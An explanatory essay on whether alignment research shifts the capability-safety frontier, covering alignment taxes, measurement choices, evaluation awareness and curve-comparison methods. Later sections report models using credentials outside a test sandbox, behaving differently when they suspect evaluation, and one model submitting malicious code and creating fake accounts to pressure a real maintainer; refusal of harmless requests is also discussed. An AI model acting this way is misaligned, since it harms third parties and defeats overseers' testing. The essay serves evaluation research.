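# Does alignment research shift the frontier between AI capability and safety, or move developers along it? How to tell

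## The production possibility frontier applied to AI safety

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their developers and users intend without causing harm. It produces training methods, filters on a model's answers, and tools for monitoring a system's behaviour. Most of these have drawbacks. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones, and monitoring adds expense and delay. So a developer usually has to weigh safety (how reliably a system avoids harmful behaviour) against capability (how well it performs useful tasks).

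A new technique can ease the tradeoff between capability and safety, letting developers make a system safer without making it less capable. It can also leave the tradeoff unchanged and only help a developer settle on a safer but weaker system. Either result raises the score on a safety test. Economists distinguish such cases with the production possibility frontier.

A microeconomics textbook from Macmillan defines the frontier as the combinations of two goods that a society can produce at full employment. An economy can reach any point on the curve or inside it, though a point inside means wasted resources. To get beyond the curve it needs more resources, better technology or both. For AI, the two goods are capability and safety, and the frontier is the best safety attainable at each level of capability with given knowledge and resources. AI researchers more often call this a "Pareto frontier",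 where improving one property means giving up some of the other.

### Three changes on one curve

Suppose tests score capability and safety from 0 to 100. With known methods and a fixed budget, a developer can build systems with (capability, safety) scores of (100, 50), (90, 70) or (80, 80), and these points lie on the frontier. Giving up the first 10 points of capability raises safety by 20, but giving up the next 10 raises it by only 10, as one would expect if developers start with the safety measures that sacrifice the least capability for each point of safety. If we approximate the frontier with straight lines between these points, the highest safety achievable at capability 85 is about 75.

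A developer that moves along the frontier from (90, 70) to (80, 80) gains safety by giving up capability. It uses only what it already knew, for instance by making a filter stricter. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, describes the same pattern, in which different stopping rules and constraint strengths lead to different points on one frontier. The best point depends on how much the developer cares about each property.

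The frontier shifts outward when new knowledge makes new combinations attainable with the same resources. If a new method lets the developer build a system with capability 90 and safety 80, the frontier has shifted, because the best safety at capability 90 used to be 70. Another Macmillan textbook illustrates such a shift with aircraft. An economy that makes 25 large jets and 20 small ones grows until it can make 30 large and 25 small, a point outside its original curve.

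Researchers can reach (90, 80) by making the capable design at (90, 70) safer or by making the safe design at (80, 80) more capable. Google DeepMind mentions both routes in its research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), and expects work on the design of AI systems to consist mostly of improving the performance of safe designs. An observer who watches only safety scores would miss that work, since safety stays at 80. Sometimes a single design choice improves both capability and safety. DeepMind's example is a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, which improves the answers and gives overseers something to read.

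Catch-up is the change most easily mistaken for a shift. A developer whose system stood at (85, 60) builds a new one at (90, 70). The new system is better on both measures, so it dominates the old one (dominance means being at least as good on every measure and better on at least one). But other developers could already build a system at (90, 70), so the frontier has not moved. Economists call this technical efficiency change. The University of Notre Dame's *Chapter 16 Outline*, from an economics course, distinguishes it from technical progress because the economy moves from inside the curve to a point on it, and the curve does not shift. A company that adopts a published training method two years late has caught up. Its users benefit, but the improvement is not evidence of a new discovery.

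Economists also count growth in resources as a cause of outward shifts, but that would be misleading when judging research. A developer that doubles its spending may well reach (90, 80) with methods everyone already knew, by running more checks on each answer or paying for more training data. This is why the new combination must be attainable *at the same cost*.

### Why a before-and-after comparison cannot settle the matter

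The most common evidence for a safety technique is a comparison of the system before and after the technique is applied. This comparison alone cannot show whether the technique shifted the frontier or moved the system along it, because that also depends on the best safety the old frontier allowed at the *new* level of capability.

Write F(C) for the best safety attainable at capability C before the technique existed. If the new system has capability C₁ and safety S₁, and cost no more to build and run, then the technique has shifted the frontier at that point when

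S₁ > F(C₁).

The condition does not include the developer's starting point, which matters only for working out how much of an improvement was catch-up. The table applies the condition to seven before-and-after pairs on the numerical curve.

| Before | After | Best safety on the old curve at the new capability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 70) | (80, 80) | 80 | Movement along the frontier |
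| (90, 70) | (80, 85) | 80 | Outward shift of at least 5, with a movement |
| (90, 70) | (80, 76) | 80 | Movement, ending 4 points inside the frontier |
| (90, 70) | (90, 80) | 70 | Outward shift of at least 10 |
| (85, 60) | (90, 70) | 70 | Catch-up |
| (85, 60) | (85, 70) | about 75 | Partial catch-up |
| (85, 60) | (90, 80) | 70 | Catch-up and an outward shift of at least 10 |

In the top three rows, developers start from the same point, lose ten points of capability and become safer. One gained from new knowledge, one only traded capability for safety, and one traded badly, since existing methods would have made it safer at the same capability. The move from (85, 60) to (85, 70) invites headlines about safety gained with no loss of capability, but existing methods, properly used, would have raised safety to about 75.

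In the last row, safety rises by 20. Catching up to the old curve at capability 85 adds 15, moving along that curve from 85 to 90 subtracts 5, and the shift adds 10. The table uses "at least" because the new system may fall short of what the new technique allows.

Ratios have the same problem. *SAHOO* defines a Capability Alignment Ratio, the gain in quality since the start divided by the accumulated drift away from aligned behaviour, so a high ratio means quality improved with little drift. A similar ratio on the numerical curve would divide capability gained by safety lost. Going from capability 80 to 90 gives 10/10, or 1. Going from 90 to 100 gives 10/20, or 0.5. The ratio halves even though the curve hasn't moved, because the curve is steeper there.

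*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations of language models fail, recommends measuring safety together with fit to users' preferences and usefulness on tasks, without assuming in advance that improving safety requires giving something up. That is sound advice, but measuring two systems this way still gives only two points. Finding F(C₁) requires running the best existing methods at many settings and recording the safety they achieve at the new system's capability level. This is laborious, and researchers presenting a new method have little incentive to tune the old ones well.

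### Shifts that cover only part of the curve

Part of a frontier can move while the rest stays fixed. Pearson's *PPF outward shifts definitions*, a set of study notes, gives the economic case, in which productivity grows in only one industry and only one side of the curve expands. Suppose a new safety technique replaces the point (80, 80) with (80, 88) and leaves (90, 70) and (100, 50) unchanged. A developer content with capability 80 gains eight points of safety, but one that insists on 100 gains none.

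Two evaluators could disagree about whether a technique shifts the frontier if they tested it at different capability levels. The most capable systems carry the largest risks, and their developers are the least willing to give up capability for safety. A technique tested only on small models may have shifted just the part of the frontier that the leading companies have already passed.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2024 essay *Safety tax functions* gives a reason to expect such unevenness. Unlike the frontier, its curve plots how much safety a technology *needs* at each level of capability to avert the risk, with both measured by the investment they take. For some problems, the curve flattens once someone finds a solution, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals, or fire-resistant materials, which work for larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. For others it keeps climbing, as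 in computer security, where each advance in the underlying systems opens new lines of attack. Many problems combine a hard part that people solve once with a smaller, ongoing effort. Cotton-Barratt expects the safety requirement for AI, as a share of investment in capability, to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If that is right, a technique that moves the frontier for today's models may do little at the level where the need is greatest.

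### The alignment tax

People in AI safety more often discuss the trade-off as a tax. The alignment tax is the performance an aligned system gives up, or the extra money or time it requires, compared with an otherwise equal unaligned one (the researcher Jan Leike treats these as three separate taxes). Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who called it "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The talk appeared online as *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020).

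On the numerical curve, the alignment tax is the horizontal distance from the unaligned system, taken here to be the one at (100, 50). A developer that wants safety of 70 gives up ten points of capability, and one that wants 80 gives up twenty. A technique's tax can therefore be stated only for a given level of safety.

Many technical papers use the word more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) equates it with the forgetting of general abilities during safety training. Young (2026) complains in *What Is the Alignment Tax?* that researchers have mostly used it to mean that "some capability was lost". The narrow definition is easy to compute, but it leaves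 out money, time and how much safety the developer gained. The top three rows of the table all have the same tax of ten by this measure.

According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax. The first is to reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. The second is to find ways to pay it, by persuading individual developers or by helping groups of them coordinate, so that no company loses out to a rival that did not pay. A newsletter summary appended to *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's own post about the talk, classes much of the work on strategy and policy as improving the ability to pay.

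The distinction fits the frontier closely. Reducing the tax on safety of 80 from twenty points of capability to ten shifts the frontier outward, because it makes (90, 80) attainable. Accepting a tax of twenty points instead of ten moves a developer along the curve from (90, 70) to (80, 80). But a developer's actual tax also falls when the developer catches up to the frontier. The developer at (85, 60) gives up fifteen points of capability for a level of safety that would require giving up only about five on the frontier. If it learns to use existing methods properly, its tax drops by two-thirds without any new research.

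The safety tax also doesn't have to fall evenly on everything a system does. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, an EA Forum post, proposes reserving very expensive safeguards for the few actions that could lead to catastrophe. If safe handling costs a hundred times as much as ordinary handling, but only 0.1% of actions need it, the whole system costs roughly 10% more. This figure is very sensitive to the share of actions that need safe handling, and at 1% the total cost nearly doubles. The scheme also depends on identifying the dangerous actions beforehand. If a reliable way of doing this is a new discovery, the saving shifts the frontier outward, but if companies could have done it all along, they are only catching up to the existing frontier.

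### Better technology or a bigger safety budget

In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (Redwood Research, 2026), Buck Shlegeris, who leads that AI safety organisation, restates the choice from the developer's side, with usefulness in place of capability on the curve above. A developer's safety budget is the most usefulness it is willing to give up for safety. Someone who wants safer AI can either improve safety technology, which pushes the frontier out so that each sacrifice of usefulness yields more safety, or enlarge the budget. When the sacrifice is small, a larger budget means adopting more safety measures. When it is large, it can mean declining to train or release a model whose risks the developer cannot control.

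A developer could build a system with capability 100 and safety 50, but it is willing to give up ten points of capability for safety, so it builds one at (90, 70). If research makes (90, 80) attainable, the developer can reach a safety of 80 by giving up the same ten points. If its staff instead persuade it to give up twenty points, it builds (80, 80). Safety is 80 in both cases, so someone looking only at the safety score could not tell them apart.

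Shlegeris describes two situations in which the model works. One is the "rushed reasonable developer", a company that shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but is under pressure, for example from a competitor a year behind that it thinks would do worse. The other is limited political will, where the company cares less about the risks but makes limited concessions to people who care more. His clearest example is an employee who can threaten to quit. If the company will accept a fixed total burden and the employee chooses the concessions, the employee will pick those that reduce risk most within that limit. In both situations the developer ends up with the most efficient safety measures, so better technology makes its systems safer.

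Shlegeris acknowledges that this link weakens when the pressure comes from outside parties with different beliefs about what is safe. A company that wants to quiet internal critics will choose the measures that do so most easily. Outside risk assessors have to concentrate on what they can justify to their audience, and the company will follow them. Legislators must name countermeasures in advance, choose ones that an inspector can verify, and expect lobbying over the details. In principle, a rule capping the yearly risk of an AI takeover at some percentage would restore the efficient trade, but Shlegeris thinks such a rule is implausible. He expects companies to run risks of 10% or 20% a year, and believes governments that agreed with those estimates would do something far more drastic than set a cap.

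Such a developer may give up its ten points of usefulness for measures that look good to a regulator and end up at (90, 60), inside the frontier. A discovery that makes (90, 80) attainable changes nothing for it unless the regulator asks for the new technique. Shlegeris concludes that advocates in this position should rate a measure by its political feasibility as well as by how much usefulness it gives up. Political feasibility depends on how easy the measure is to explain and check, and on who happens to like it. He expects the development of dangerous AI to involve both kinds of situation and, although he often uses the model, thinks the kind it doesn't fit is plausibly more important. Even a well-measured outward shift is therefore much stronger evidence about what developers could do than about what they will do.

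### Four answers, and the order of the tests

People who write about alignment research give four answers to whether it moves the frontier. Some say it lowers the alignment tax, and they can cite Niu and colleagues, who report better safety than earlier methods achieved with no loss of accuracy in mathematics, coding or following instructions. Others hold that the trade-off is largely intrinsic. Young derives a part of the tax that remains however large the model grows, wherever the data tie safety to a capability. A third view is that much alignment research is capability research. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Some go as far as to speak of a negative alignment tax. The fourth view is that the frontier moves but developers use the gain to increase capability,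 a form of risk compensation. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors, warns that technical safety research alone may therefore not be enough.

These answers conflict less than they seem to. The tax can fall a long way even if it cannot fall below some minimum. The frontier can also shift without the systems on sale getting safer. If the new curve runs through (90, 80) and (100, 60), a developer that was content with safety of 70 at capability 90 can keep safety at 70 and raise capability to about 95.

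The different answers need different tests, done in order. An evaluator first has to choose measures of capability, safety and cost, since every later conclusion depends on them. The next steps are to compare whole trade-off curves with and without the technique, and then to ask whether part of the trade-off is unavoidable in theory. The evaluator can then interpret published results on safety training and separate gains in safety from gains in general capability. Studying shifts across the industry and over the years requires data on many developers. The last step is to study how developers respond when safety becomes easier to achieve, which is possible only after a shift has occurred.

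## Choosing measures of capability, safety and cost

The condition for an outward shift, S₁ > F(C₁), does not specify how to measure safety (S), capability (C) or cost. Two people who choose different measures can disagree about whether the same technique shifts the frontier outward.

### Leike's three taxes

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's early language models, divides the alignment tax into three parts. The performance tax is the ability a model loses by being aligned. The development tax is the researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate the model's answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into one aligned enough to release.

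Leike guesses that aligning InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The process took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three, because the team could reuse its data and code. Most of the cost of developing the alignment process doesn't depend on the size of the model, so the percentage can fall without any new discovery. For example, a $10 million alignment effort is 10% of the cost of a $100 million model and 1% of a $1 billion model's.

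Developers have usually measured the performance tax in points lost on benchmarks. Leike prefers to measure it in computing power. If an aligned model scores lower on a task than the unaligned model, and needs T% more computation when answering to match the unaligned model's score, the tax is T%. For example, a model that must always write two answers and keep the better one to match that score has a tax of 100%.

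In Leike's other example, a model needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10% to get a tax of 40%, which counts all four answers as extra. Under the rule that makes best-of-two a tax of 100%, only three of the answers are extra, so the tax is 30%. An evaluator comparing two techniques should therefore choose the counting rule first. The method also assumes that more computation can restore the lost score, which may not be true if training has erased some knowledge.

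Comparing the aligned and unaligned models on benchmarks leaves out the development and time-to-deployment taxes and captures only part of the performance tax. Benchmarks can show a tax even when users find the aligned model much better. InstructGPT lost points on some question-answering and translation benchmarks, yet people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Benchmarks can also miss a loss. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its competitors had, and these made some legitimate uses harder, which Leike counts as a performance tax. The competitors' products were more widely adopted, though he notes that they differed in other ways too.

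How much each tax matters depends on what the system is for. Leike thinks a performance tax of even 10% might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a model, since customers can easily switch. For AI systems that do alignment research, he thinks a tax of tenfold or even a hundredfold could be acceptable. If such research costs 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% raises its cost to only 11% of the model's. Delay is more serious for these systems, because safety research has to keep up with capabilities. An evaluator who combines computing power, money and time into one cost figure is therefore making an assumption about the system's purpose.

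### What "safety" and "usefulness" refer to

An appendix to Shlegeris's post for Redwood Research defines the two axes in several ways. One pair of definitions compares the risk from acting with the risk from not acting. Safety is the probability that the developer's own AI doesn't cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness is the probability that other people don't cause one. Another definition treats usefulness as effective speed, which is the developer's rate of progress relative to what it would be if the developer ignored the risk from its own AI. For example, a safeguard that slows all the developer's work by 20% turns a twelve-month project into a fifteen-month one.

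AI control researchers, who design safeguards meant to work even against a hostile model, have used a third pair of measures. They define safety as how well things go if the model is scheming (secretly working against its developer), and usefulness as how well things go if it isn't. In practice, they approximate safety by the chance of catastrophe if the model is scheming.

Shlegeris says the choice of measures matters little for his argument, but it can reverse the conclusion about a technique. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being a schemer, a schemer has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an honest model causes none. A developer can adopt a training method that makes scheming less likely or a monitor that makes it less dangerous. Each slows the developer by 5%.

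| | Chance the model is scheming | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall risk from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Training method | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Monitor | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The two techniques are equally good when judged by the overall risk from acting. But the training method doesn't reduce the risk if the model is scheming, so by that measure it appears only to slow the developer down. The control researchers' definition suits their purpose of finding safeguards that hold in the worst case, but it is useless for judging a method that aims to make the worst case rarer.

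The definition of usefulness matters less often. If slower progress always means more risk from other people's AI, then speed and the risk from not acting rank all systems in the same order, so a system beyond the frontier on one measure is also beyond it on the other, though by a different distance. The choice of measure can change the verdict only when the rankings differ. This can happen when a company publishes a safety technique and its rivals adopt it, because the risk from other people's systems falls but the company works no faster.

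### The omitted-axis error

A plot of capability against safety leaves out everything else a technique affects. If the technique improves safety by making something worse that isn't on the plot, a movement along the frontier looks like an outward shift.

Suppose a developer has a system that scores 90 on capability and 70 on safety, and answers 98% of harmless requests. A new method raises safety to 80 and leaves capability at 90, but the system now answers only 88% of harmless requests. The capability score doesn't reflect this drop because the tests contain none of the requests the system refuses. If the developer could have reached the same safety score with the same refusal rate by making its old filter stricter, the new method has not shifted the frontier.

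Write Z for the share of harmless requests answered. The best attainable safety then depends on both capability and Z, and the condition for a shift becomes

S₁ > F(C₁, Z₁).

The error is to compare S₁ with F(C₁, Z₀), where Z₀ is the share of harmless requests the system used to answer. In the example, that comparison shows a gain of ten points because F(90, 98%) is 70. But the system now answers only 88% of harmless requests, and F(90, 88%) is 80, so there is no gain.

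The same thing happens when other measures are left out. A developer may use more computing power to have a second model check each answer, or spend three more months on testing. Training a model to be cautious could worsen its calibration (how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right). A model that gets better at refusing dangerous requests might also flatter its users more, so that one safety property improves while another gets worse.

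Adding axes, however, makes dominance harder to show. If a technique has no effect on ten measures but random variation makes each independently come out slightly worse half the time, the chance that none gets worse is less than one in a thousand. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance how large a drop counts as a loss, and repeat the tests often enough to detect it. This is not standard practice. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. It also cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning that the leading systems' scores were close together. A real loss of capability may not show on such a test.

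Omitting an axis can also hide an improvement. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, sells one of its most capable models in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. If they are as strong, Anthropic has shifted the frontier in a way that a plot of benchmark scores against safety would not show. If they are slightly weaker, part of the 55% reduction came from moving along the frontier.

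### Two measurements of hidden costs

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured how the cost of safety training varies with the user's language. They compared each of four openly available models with a version that lacked its safety training, using 1,800 prompts that look sensitive but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The prompts were split evenly among English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Ordinary harmless tasks rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour, so tests built from ordinary tasks miss much of its cost.

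Another language model, GPT-5-mini, judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. The safety cost is how often the version without safety training won. The table gives the average safety cost in the five other languages minus that in English, in percentage points. The right-hand column covers only pairs whose answers were similar in length, because a judge may favour longer answers.

| Model | All pairs | Pairs of similar length |
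|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently reduces a model's usefulness more for people who use languages other than English, but this clearly holds for only two of the four models. In Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, safety training protected users fairly evenly across languages, but the models lost more usefulness outside English. Qwen3 shows the opposite because its safety training often failed to take effect outside English. Those users kept more of the model's usefulness but got less protection, which is movement along the frontier.

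The judge's verdicts seem reliable. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese picked the same winner as the judge in 88–93% of the pairs where both chose one. As a further check, Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in whether 20,000 of the training examples concerned safety. The cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. This result supports their method, but it reproduces Qwen3's exceptional pattern, not the main claim.

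Counting only refusals would have missed much of the loss of helpfulness. Refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest of the three sets of prompts. On the other two, the models with and without safety training often refused at nearly the same rate, and the safety-trained models did worse mainly because their answers had fewer practical steps and were less complete. An evaluator who tests only in English and counts only refusals could therefore find almost no loss from a technique that makes answers noticeably worse for most of the world.

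The omitted axis can also be another value that the developer wants the model to respect. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) had four models judge actions in social situations before and after an intervention meant to strengthen or weaken one value. Their dataset has 29,568 items and covers 56 specific values in ten groups, such as security, power and hedonism, taken from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The gain is the change in the target value. The tax measures how strongly the changes in different values rise and fall together across situations, and is low when each value changes independently.

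In one experiment, Chen and Shen trained a small Qwen3 model to place less weight on power, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. About a third of the way through training, the gain was 0.120 and the tax was 0.126. By the end, the gain had fallen to 0.109 and the tax had risen to 0.158, so the earlier version was better on both measures. Someone who tested only the model's attitude to power would have seen two similar gains and missed the 25% rise in the tax.

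This tax is more a warning sign than a measure of harm. Chen and Shen count any joint movement of values, even a welcome one, so training that made a model both more security-minded and more benevolent could score badly. The tax also varies little. When they steered the models with examples in the prompt instead of training, the gains ranged from −0.18 to 0.83, but the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15, with standard deviations of 0.01 or 0.02. A high tax is a reason to check which other values moved, and then to judge separately whether the movement was harmful.

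### Whether the safety score measures safety

Even a complete set of axes is of little use if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. Recent results on Claude Mythos 5.2 illustrate the problem. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that this happened in 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5, 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Since Mythos 5.2 is also more capable than Mythos 5, it looks better on both axes.

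However, the model may often suspect that it is being watched. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined an early version of Mythos 5.2 and found that it considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This evaluation awareness can make the frontier appear to shift when the model's behavior in real use has not changed.

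The arithmetic is simple. Let a be the share of test scenarios that a model recognises as tests, r its rate of misbehaviour in those, and u its rate in the rest. The test then shows a misbehaviour rate of

m = a·r + (1 − a)·u.

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate is about 32%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 96% of tests, the measured rate falls to 3.5%. The developer would report a ninefold improvement, but users whose requests never look like tests would see no change.

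The same formula gives a rough limit on how much of the Mythos result awareness could explain. If a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, then u = m/(1 − a), the highest value consistent with the measured rate. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by cheema (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, gives one estimate of a, based on Anthropic's published audits. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. It had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

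If 43% applied to the sandbox test, the rate for Mythos 5.2 in unrecognised scenarios would be at most 3.1/0.57, or about 5%. That is far below 39%, so most of the improvement would be real. If 96% applied, the rate could be as high as 3.1/0.04, or about 78%, and the test would rule out very little. Neither share comes from the sandbox test. The 43% is probably the better guide, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that. But the 43% estimate depends on tools that may miss some awareness, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

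Awareness can also shift a score in the other direction. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the internet accessible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). AISI found no real-world harm.

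In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

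Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic may have shifted the frontier if the cause was training, but if it was awareness, only the measurement has changed.

### Checks on a safety score

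The most direct check is to report misbehaviour separately for scenarios in which the model suspected a test and those in which it didn't. cheema uses the term evaluation invariance for how far a model behaves the same either way, and complains that Anthropic reports how common test awareness is but gives little or no estimate of its effect. Comparing the two groups would still need care, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may be more extreme and so more likely to produce misbehaviour anyway.

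If tests are written after a model's training and kept private, the model can't have learned the answers, but it can still notice that a situation looks artificial. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) recommends realistic data and tool responses, since inconsistencies can reveal a test. It also lists OpenAI's own checks, which combine fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, and auditing agents that search for misbehaviour. Unlike a fixed list of questions, these agents can follow up a suspicious answer.

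Records of what models actually did are valuable because serious misbehaviour may be rare. If a model passes 100 independent scenarios without incident, the result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. Finding rarer problems takes far more cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search Anthropic made after its models gained access to real companies' systems during exercises they had been told were simulations. A first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, closely reviewed 9.2 million of them, and found no further case as severe.

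Those transcripts came largely from testing and training, so they can't replace monitoring of ordinary use. But people may give a new model harder or riskier work than they gave the old one, so a change in the rate of incidents in ordinary use can reflect the tasks as much as the model. Real incidents can still reveal problems that tests missed. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

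### What to record before a comparison

Many disputes about shifts come from details that nobody wrote down. The number of attempts an attacker gets is a good example. A filter that stops 95% of attacks will let at least one through about 40% of the time if an attacker makes ten independent attempts, so "95% safe" and "60% safe" can describe the same filter. Before comparing two systems, an evaluator should record:

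- **Systems:** the exact model versions, and which filters, monitors and other safeguards were running.
- **Capability:** the tests and languages, and whether the tests are hard enough to reveal a loss.
- **Safety:** the harm in question, whether the measure assumes a scheming model, who judges the answers, and how many attempts an attacker gets.
- **Cost:** computation per answer, development spending and delay, with the rule for counting each.
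- **Side effects:** refusals of harmless requests, the quality of the remaining answers, calibration and other safety properties, with the largest acceptable drop in each.
- **Test conditions:** how often the model suspected a test, its behaviour when it did and when it didn't, and any evidence from real use.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of runs and the margin of error on every score.

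## Testing one technique by comparing whole trade-off curves

With the measures chosen, an evaluator can look for F(C₁), the old frontier's safety at the new system's capability. Nearly every safety method has a setting that controls its strength. A filter blocks a request when its danger score passes a threshold, and the developer picks the threshold. In safety training, the developer decides how many safety examples to include or how heavily to penalise bad answers. Running a method at many settings traces its own curve, from weak protection that sacrifices little to strong protection that sacrifices a lot. The test then goes as follows:

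1. Start every method from the same base model, with the same data, computing budget and allowance for tuning.
2. Include the best existing methods, and also the cheap mixtures described below.
3. Run each method at several settings, from weak to strong.
4. Plot the results and drop any point that another setting of the same method dominates.
5. Compare the curves at equal capability and equal cost.
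6. Repeat the runs with different random starting points and report how much the results vary.

Suppose a company tests an old and a new filter at three thresholds each.

| Harmless requests refused | Attacks blocked by the old filter | Attacks blocked by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 86% |
| 2% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 96% | 94% |

If the company ran the old filter at the 1% setting and releases the new one at the 5% setting, it can truthfully announce that the share of attacks blocked has risen from 80% to 94%. But the old filter would have blocked 96% at the same refusal rate, so the new filter is two points worse at that setting. At the 1% setting, the new filter does shift the frontier, by six points. The curves cross, so neither filter is better at every setting. A company that can't tolerate more than 1% of harmless requests being refused should switch, and one that can tolerate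 5% should keep the old filter.

Tuning one method more than another can make it look better when it isn't. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, and all settings of both methods are equally good. A researcher who tries 20 settings of the new method and three of the old, and reports the best score for each, will on average find the new method two points ahead. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the settings on one set of test questions and reporting scores on another. Repeating runs also helps. With one run per method, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so chance could easily produce a three-point lead. Averaging five runs of each method reduces that standard deviation to about 1.3 points.

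### The mixture baseline

A developer with two systems can easily create a range of others by sending some requests to one and the rest to the other. Suppose the two systems have (capability, safety) scores of (100, 50) and (80, 80). If each handles half the requests, chosen at random, the average scores are (90, 65). A new method that scores (90, 64) is therefore worse than this mix, even though neither original system beats it on both scores.

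Random routing gives points on the straight line between the two systems. To count as a shift, a new method has to beat both that line and the other known methods, which already reach (90, 70) on the numerical curve.

The line applies only to measures that average over requests. An attacker can try again, and if half of all requests are randomly sent to the weaker system, five attempts will reach it at least once 97% of the time. Against a persistent attacker, random routing is therefore nearly as weak as the weaker system alone. A developer can do better by sending suspicious requests to the system with stronger protection. This requires a classifier to identify those requests, and the better the classifier, the further the result rises above the line.

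### Averaging a model's weights

Another kind of mixture blends the models themselves. If θ₀ stands for a model's parameters before alignment training and θ₁ for its parameters afterwards, the blend is

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

and moving α from 0 to 1 gives a whole curve with no further training.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, followed the procedure above closely. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on human preferences, and its scores on translation and reading comprehension fell as its preference score rose. They then tested half a dozen remedies at various strengths, including stopping early, penalising large changes to the parameters and training only a small add-on to the model. Every remedy that preserved more ability also lowered the preference score. The simplest remedy, averaging the model's parameters from before and after this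 training, had a better trade-off curve than nearly all the others. It also beat replaying old training data on two of three benchmarks, although replay takes far more computation.

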